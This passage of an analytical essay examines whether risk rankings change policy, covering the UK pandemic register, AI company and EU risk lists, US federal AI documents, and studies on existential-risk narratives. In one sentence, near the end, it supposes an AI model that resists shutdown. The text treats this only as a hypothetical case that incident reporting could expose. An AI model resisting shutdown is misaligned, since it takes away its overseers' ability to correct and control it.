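Several states then tried the same approach. Richard Minard, who directed the Northeast Center for Comparative Risk at Vermont Law School, described projects in Vermont, Louisiana and Washington. State budgets were shrinking while the public expected more environmental protection, so officials wanted a defensible way to set priorities. Minard thought the early record was good.

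The director of a centre for comparative risk is well informed but not neutral. Also, a state that volunteers for such a project probably already wants to change its priorities, so some of the changes that follow would have happened anyway. A fairer test would compare spending in these states, before and after their projects, with spending over the same years in similar states that had no project.

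Other researchers have studied whether the public can rank risks well. A group at Carnegie Mellon University gave people standard descriptions of the dangers at a fictional middle school and asked them to rank the dangers, first alone and then in groups. Experiments like this can test whether people understand the information and whether discussion brings their rankings closer together, but because the school is fictional, they can't test whether it would spend its money differently afterwards.

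Rankings that the public helps make might still be easier to act on. The EPA's staff and the public disagreed about hazardous waste, so an administrator who followed the staff would have faced angry voters living near the sites. If some of those residents had helped make the ranking and had seen the evidence on indoor air, the administrator might have been freer to act. This argument for involving the public is plausible, but neither the state projects nor the fictional school clearly tests it.

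### The pandemic at the top of the UK register

The UK's risk assessment had a more clearly defined use than the EPA's. An internal government guide shows that officials used a risk's position on the matrix to judge whether it needed its own plan. Red risks probably did, while general plans for common consequences, such as power cuts or evacuations, would be enough for most others.

Before COVID-19, pandemic influenza ranked highest on the public register, and the government's preparations matched that rank. Officials wrote a strategy and rehearsed their response.

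The preparations nevertheless failed in several ways. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, examined the country's readiness. NHS Providers (2024), which represents NHS trusts, summarises its conclusion that five major flaws in risk assessment materially affected preparedness:

- Officials relied too much on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic.
- They planned to cope with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread.
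- They paid too little attention to how one risk could set off others.
- They failed to appreciate long-term risks and their effect on vulnerable people.
- They did not connect the assessment of risk closely enough with the strategy for dealing with it.

Planning for a single scenario left out other diseases and also determined what officials thought was possible. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* explains that planners treated a certain level of illness and death as inevitable, so they did not consider how to suppress the disease. Under that assumption, officials need more hospital beds and places to store bodies, and have much less need for a system that can test millions of people and trace their contacts.

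The 2017 public register had a separate entry for emerging infectious diseases other than influenza, in which officials estimated that an outbreak would kill up to 100 people. COVID-19 had features of both entries, because it was a new disease that wasn't influenza but spread as widely as a pandemic. Because officials had divided the category this way, they had no suitable plan for COVID-19.

A high rank also did not ensure that officials fixed problems they already knew about. In 2016 a large rehearsal called Exercise Cygnus showed that the UK's capacity was "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. According to the Inquiry, the government failed to learn the lessons. By then the risk already ranked about as high as it could on the matrix, so a higher rank would not have helped.

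Vulnerable people were neglected partly because of how the government measured harm. Its guide scored human welfare with figures such as the number of deaths, casualties and people needing shelter. These totals would be the same whether a disease killed mostly care-home residents or struck at random. They also largely leave out people whom the response itself might harm, such as children who lose months of school or people trapped at home with a violent partner. An official could complete the assessment correctly without identifying vulnerable people or considering what help they would need.

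The scenario may also have slowed the response once the virus arrived. The former cabinet secretary Mark Sedwill told the Inquiry that the government was slow to act decisively because it focused too much on how likely the worst-case scenario was, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. His testimony is closer to evidence of cause than a match between a rank and a budget is, because he was there when ministers made the decisions. But it is one person's recollection, given more than three years later, and the effect it describes was harmful.

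The Inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios. It also wanted the government to stop giving one department the lead in whole-system emergencies, which affect many parts of society at once, and to put the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them.

The UK Government has accepted much of this criticism. It reported in 2026 that its pandemic planning, which had covered only influenza, now covers all five routes by which diseases spread. It has also held its largest ever pandemic exercise and strengthened the Cabinet Office's role. But it still says the system works through the lead-department model, so it has only partly followed that recommendation.

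These reforms followed a disaster and a public inquiry. A change in the ranking did not cause them, because a pandemic was already at the top. The UK case suggests that a high rank can get a risk its own plan, but that the plan's quality depends on the scenario and on whether anyone has to fix the weaknesses that rehearsals expose.

### Which AI risks companies and the EU cover

AI companies choose which risks to manage by their own rules, which have little to do with expert rankings. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. In the April 2025 version, three kinds of capability met these conditions: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

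An AI-designed pathogen easily meets these criteria, because testers can measure whether a model helps someone make one and the deaths would be irreversible. Concentration of power may be plausible, severe and hard to reverse, but it meets the criteria less clearly, because companies dominated markets long before AI and testers can't measure how much influence a model's owner will have in five years. Job losses also fit less well, because they are gradual and a government can partly make up for them with benefits and retraining.

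These conditions suit a document meant to decide when a model needs safeguards, since safeguards on a model can do little about the concentration of power or job losses. Leaving out such risks is a problem only if readers mistake OpenAI's list for one of the worst AI risks, or if no one else deals with the risks it omits.

The EU's code of practice has a similar emphasis. It requires every company that signs it to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, but have more freedom to decide what those are. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to summarise how it meets the code, so the EU's list has had a documented effect on what at least one company publishes.

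The risk lists in OpenAI's framework and the EU code overlap with the Delphi experts' top risks, but the Delphi study can't be the reason, because both documents came out before its survey opened in September 2025. The documents may have had some influence on the experts, many of whom study AI governance and probably knew both.

### What US government documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared the Delphi ratings with 684 US federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 20, 2026, including laws, bills and executive orders. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored how well each document covered each of the 24 risks. A brief mention of a risk scored 2, and a description of specific measures against it, typically in a paragraph or more, scored 3, or "good coverage".

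The table shows these results alongside the two lists. Its first column of figures gives the chance of catastrophe that the Delphi experts expected even with pragmatic mitigations.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | OpenAI tracks it | One of the EU code's four | US documents that mention it | US documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | Yes | Yes | 123 | 40 |
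| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | Mostly | Mostly | 112 | 48 |
| Environmental harm | 12% | No | No | 38 | 2 |
| Power centralisation | 11% | No | No | 21 | 1 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | No | No | 36 | 7 |
| AI misalignment | 9% | Partly | Yes | 38 | 10 |
| Competitive dynamics | 7% | No | No | 251 | 41 |

("Mostly" reflects the fact that neither list includes autonomous weapons.)

Environmental harm, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment get far less attention than their ratings imply. Experts gave environmental harm the same chance of catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks, but 24 times as many documents cover weapons and cyberattacks well. AI misalignment also gets little coverage. The most widely mentioned risk, security vulnerabilities in AI systems, appears in 332 documents (49%).

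Mentions alone are a poor measure of how well documents cover a risk. More than a third of the documents mention competitive dynamics, but only 16% of those cover it well. A bill can open with a warning about an AI race but contain no provisions to slow it.

Risks with low coverage in the study may still be regulated, because the study's archive, AGORA, mostly leaves out general laws that apply to AI but were not written for it. This matters most for the three risks that seem neglected. Competition law can block a merger between AI companies without mentioning AI. Employment law protects a worker whose job is changing whether or not software is the cause, and environmental permits cover a data centre's generators as they do a factory's. Older laws also cover weapons built with AI, but Congress has had more reason to write new rules for a model that can explain how to make a pathogen.

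The counts also give a bill that never reached a vote the same weight as a major executive order. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the mapping project, found that the language model sometimes marked documents as covering a risk because they used the language of governance. The project's *AI Governance Map* says that the model misapplied the "governance failure" category so badly that its high count, 267 documents in the federal study, is unusable. An appendix to the study also swaps the definitions of "fraud and scams" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the counts were swapped too, the weapons category would have 160 mentions instead of 112.

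Lawmakers may also be right and the ranking wrong. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, and a senator who doubts that AI has a 12% chance of causing an environmental catastrophe by 2030 has good reason to spend less time on it than the ranking suggests. AI-specific federal documents rarely address these three risks in detail, but finding out whether American law as a whole neglects them would require a study of competition, labour and environmental law.

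### Vulnerable industries

Hung and colleagues made a similar comparison for industries. Experts rated finance and insurance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 of the 684 documents (14%) mention the sector. Among documents that discuss fraud, only 20% mention finance and insurance. Public administration appears in 392 documents, although experts gave it a median vulnerability rating above 4 for only three risks.

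To measure these gaps, Hung and colleagues converted each vulnerability rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. For finance and fraud, the gap is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. It would close completely only if every document about fraud mentioned finance, including those about fake academic work or cloned voices in election calls, which no sensible government would aim for. They accept that the two quantities are not really comparable and that their scores can only rank the sectors roughly.

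The scores for each risk are then squared and averaged. Squaring removes the minus signs, so a sector with much more coverage than its rating implies would score the same as one with much less. This hardly affects finance, whose gaps are nearly all in the same direction, but it could distort the result for public administration.

Finance is also among the most heavily regulated industries in America, mostly under laws that don't mention AI. Banks already have to manage fraud, so a low count may mean that older rules already cover the risk. Hung and colleagues argue that those rules may still miss problems such as opaque automated decisions and manipulation by algorithms. Their study identifies finance and health care as places to check for gaps, but it doesn't show that the gaps exist.

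### Scares and rankings

In 2026 the US government issued an executive order setting up a voluntary system for officials to access advanced AI models before release. The trade publication TechTarget attributes the order to a cybersecurity scare, including reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software weaknesses at unprecedented speed. It calls the order one of the most significant American actions on AI so far.

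The order also matches the Delphi ranking, which put weapons and cyberattacks near the top, but the match alone doesn't show that one led to the other. TechTarget's account suggests a different cause. The timing of the reports is only moderate evidence for that cause, since officials could already have been working on the idea.

Security threats probably provoke faster responses because someone is already responsible for dealing with them. If a model can break into a power company's network, the government can call on cyber agencies and experts who know what to test. If AI gradually gives a few companies control over most of the economy, there is no single day when officials must respond, and competition authorities, tax officials and labour departments can each assume that someone else is responsible. TechTarget makes this argument about fairness, accountability and jobs as well as the concentration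 of power.

The older cases fit the same pattern. Reilly's advisers complained about lurching from one chemical to the next, and the UK reformed its pandemic planning after COVID-19 rather than after Exercise Cygnus. But scares that led to action are easier to remember than those that didn't. A proper comparison would list incidents and rankings without looking at what followed, then count how often incidents and rankings each led to a new policy. Without such a count, it is reasonable to suspect that scares influence governments more than rankings do, but not to say by how much.

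If the suspicion is right, a ranking may be most useful in the weeks after a scare. Officials under pressure to act tend to adopt an existing plan. A ranking that had identified several risks with the same cause could help them choose a response that reduced other risks as well as the one in the news.

### Uses of the Delphi study so far

The Delphi researchers wanted their results to influence decisions. Slattery told MIT Sloan that a main aim was to work out "who needs to do what differently". MIT's summary of the study calls for stronger safeguards, enforceable rules and international coordination.

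The clearest use of the results since their publication in June 2026 is the comparison with federal documents. Some of the people who worked on it (Saeri, Slattery, Mylius and Neil Thompson) also worked on the Delphi study. The comparison can't show whether the results influenced policy, because all its documents date from more than four months before the results came out.

Trade journalists have cited the study too. TechTarget used it to ask whether governments are responding to the full range of AI risks or mainly to those that fit existing security policy. That is a good question, but the article isn't evidence that the ranking has changed policy.

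No government or company appears to have publicly credited the study with changing a rule, a budget or a product, but six months is a short time for that to happen. Hung and colleagues found that some federal measures took more than a year to pass, and one took 664 days. A bill introduced in June 2026 that took as long would become law in spring 2028. Companies and agencies can change internal plans much faster, but they often don't publish them. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia would be one place to look for such changes, because it paid for the study and belongs to one of the sectors that experts rated most vulnerable.

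Simple evidence could show whether the ranking had influenced decisions. A regulator could publish its priorities before and after reading the ranking, with its reasons for each change. Researchers could also send the ranking to a randomly chosen half of a group of local authorities and compare the two halves' plans a year later. If the plans were the same, the ranking had probably made little difference.

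### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics worry that rankings of catastrophic risks could make policy worse. If officials and the public concentrate on extinction, they may pay less attention to people AI already harms, such as benefit claimants whom a faulty system wrongly rejects.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions on a single topic, which was existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. The fourth read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants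 then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

In the first experiment, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller, uncertain amount in the third. If people had a limited amount of concern to divide between the two, ratings for immediate harms should have fallen. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

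In the second experiment, however, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so three or four would seem significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result was just short of statistical significance. They found no such drop in the third and largest experiment, which had 4,800 people. The evidence therefore weighs against crowding out in public opinion, though reading about existential risk may still make people think present harms are slightly less serious.

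The experiments took place in 2024 and measured opinions right after people had read a few headlines. Years of news coverage might have a different effect. More importantly, a person can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about fraud, but a parliamentary committee with time for only ten hearings a year can't add one on extinction without dropping another. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts the experiments as evidence about individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

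Critics have suggested several ways that talk of extinction could distract from present harms. One is that it gives technology executives a leading role in policy debates, which they use to argue for regulating themselves. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, agrees that self-regulation could distract from present harms but questions whether talk of existential risk makes these executives prominent. They run some of the world's largest companies, so ministers would probably listen to them anyway. The analysis also argues that worry about extinction can strengthen the case for regulating AI now, and that rules against current harms may reduce existential risk too. Compulsory incident reporting is one possible example, because it could expose both a biased benefits system and a model that resists shutdown.

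The risk of extinction may also attract less attention than other AI risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Campaigners who want public pressure for AI regulation would therefore do better to talk about children than about extinction. Ministers and philanthropists, who decide how to spend the money, may respond differently.

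Budgets would test crowding out more directly than opinions do. Suppose a research funder gives $10 million a year to work on present harms and then starts a $5 million programme on catastrophic risks. If the budget for present harms stays at $10 million, the new programme probably added money, but if it falls to $5 million, the new programme probably displaced existing work, unless the funder had already planned the cut. Researchers could check this across many funders, and could do the same with parliamentary hearings and regulators' staff. Until they do, nobody can say with confidence whether institutions that take extinction more seriously do less about the harms AI is causing now.
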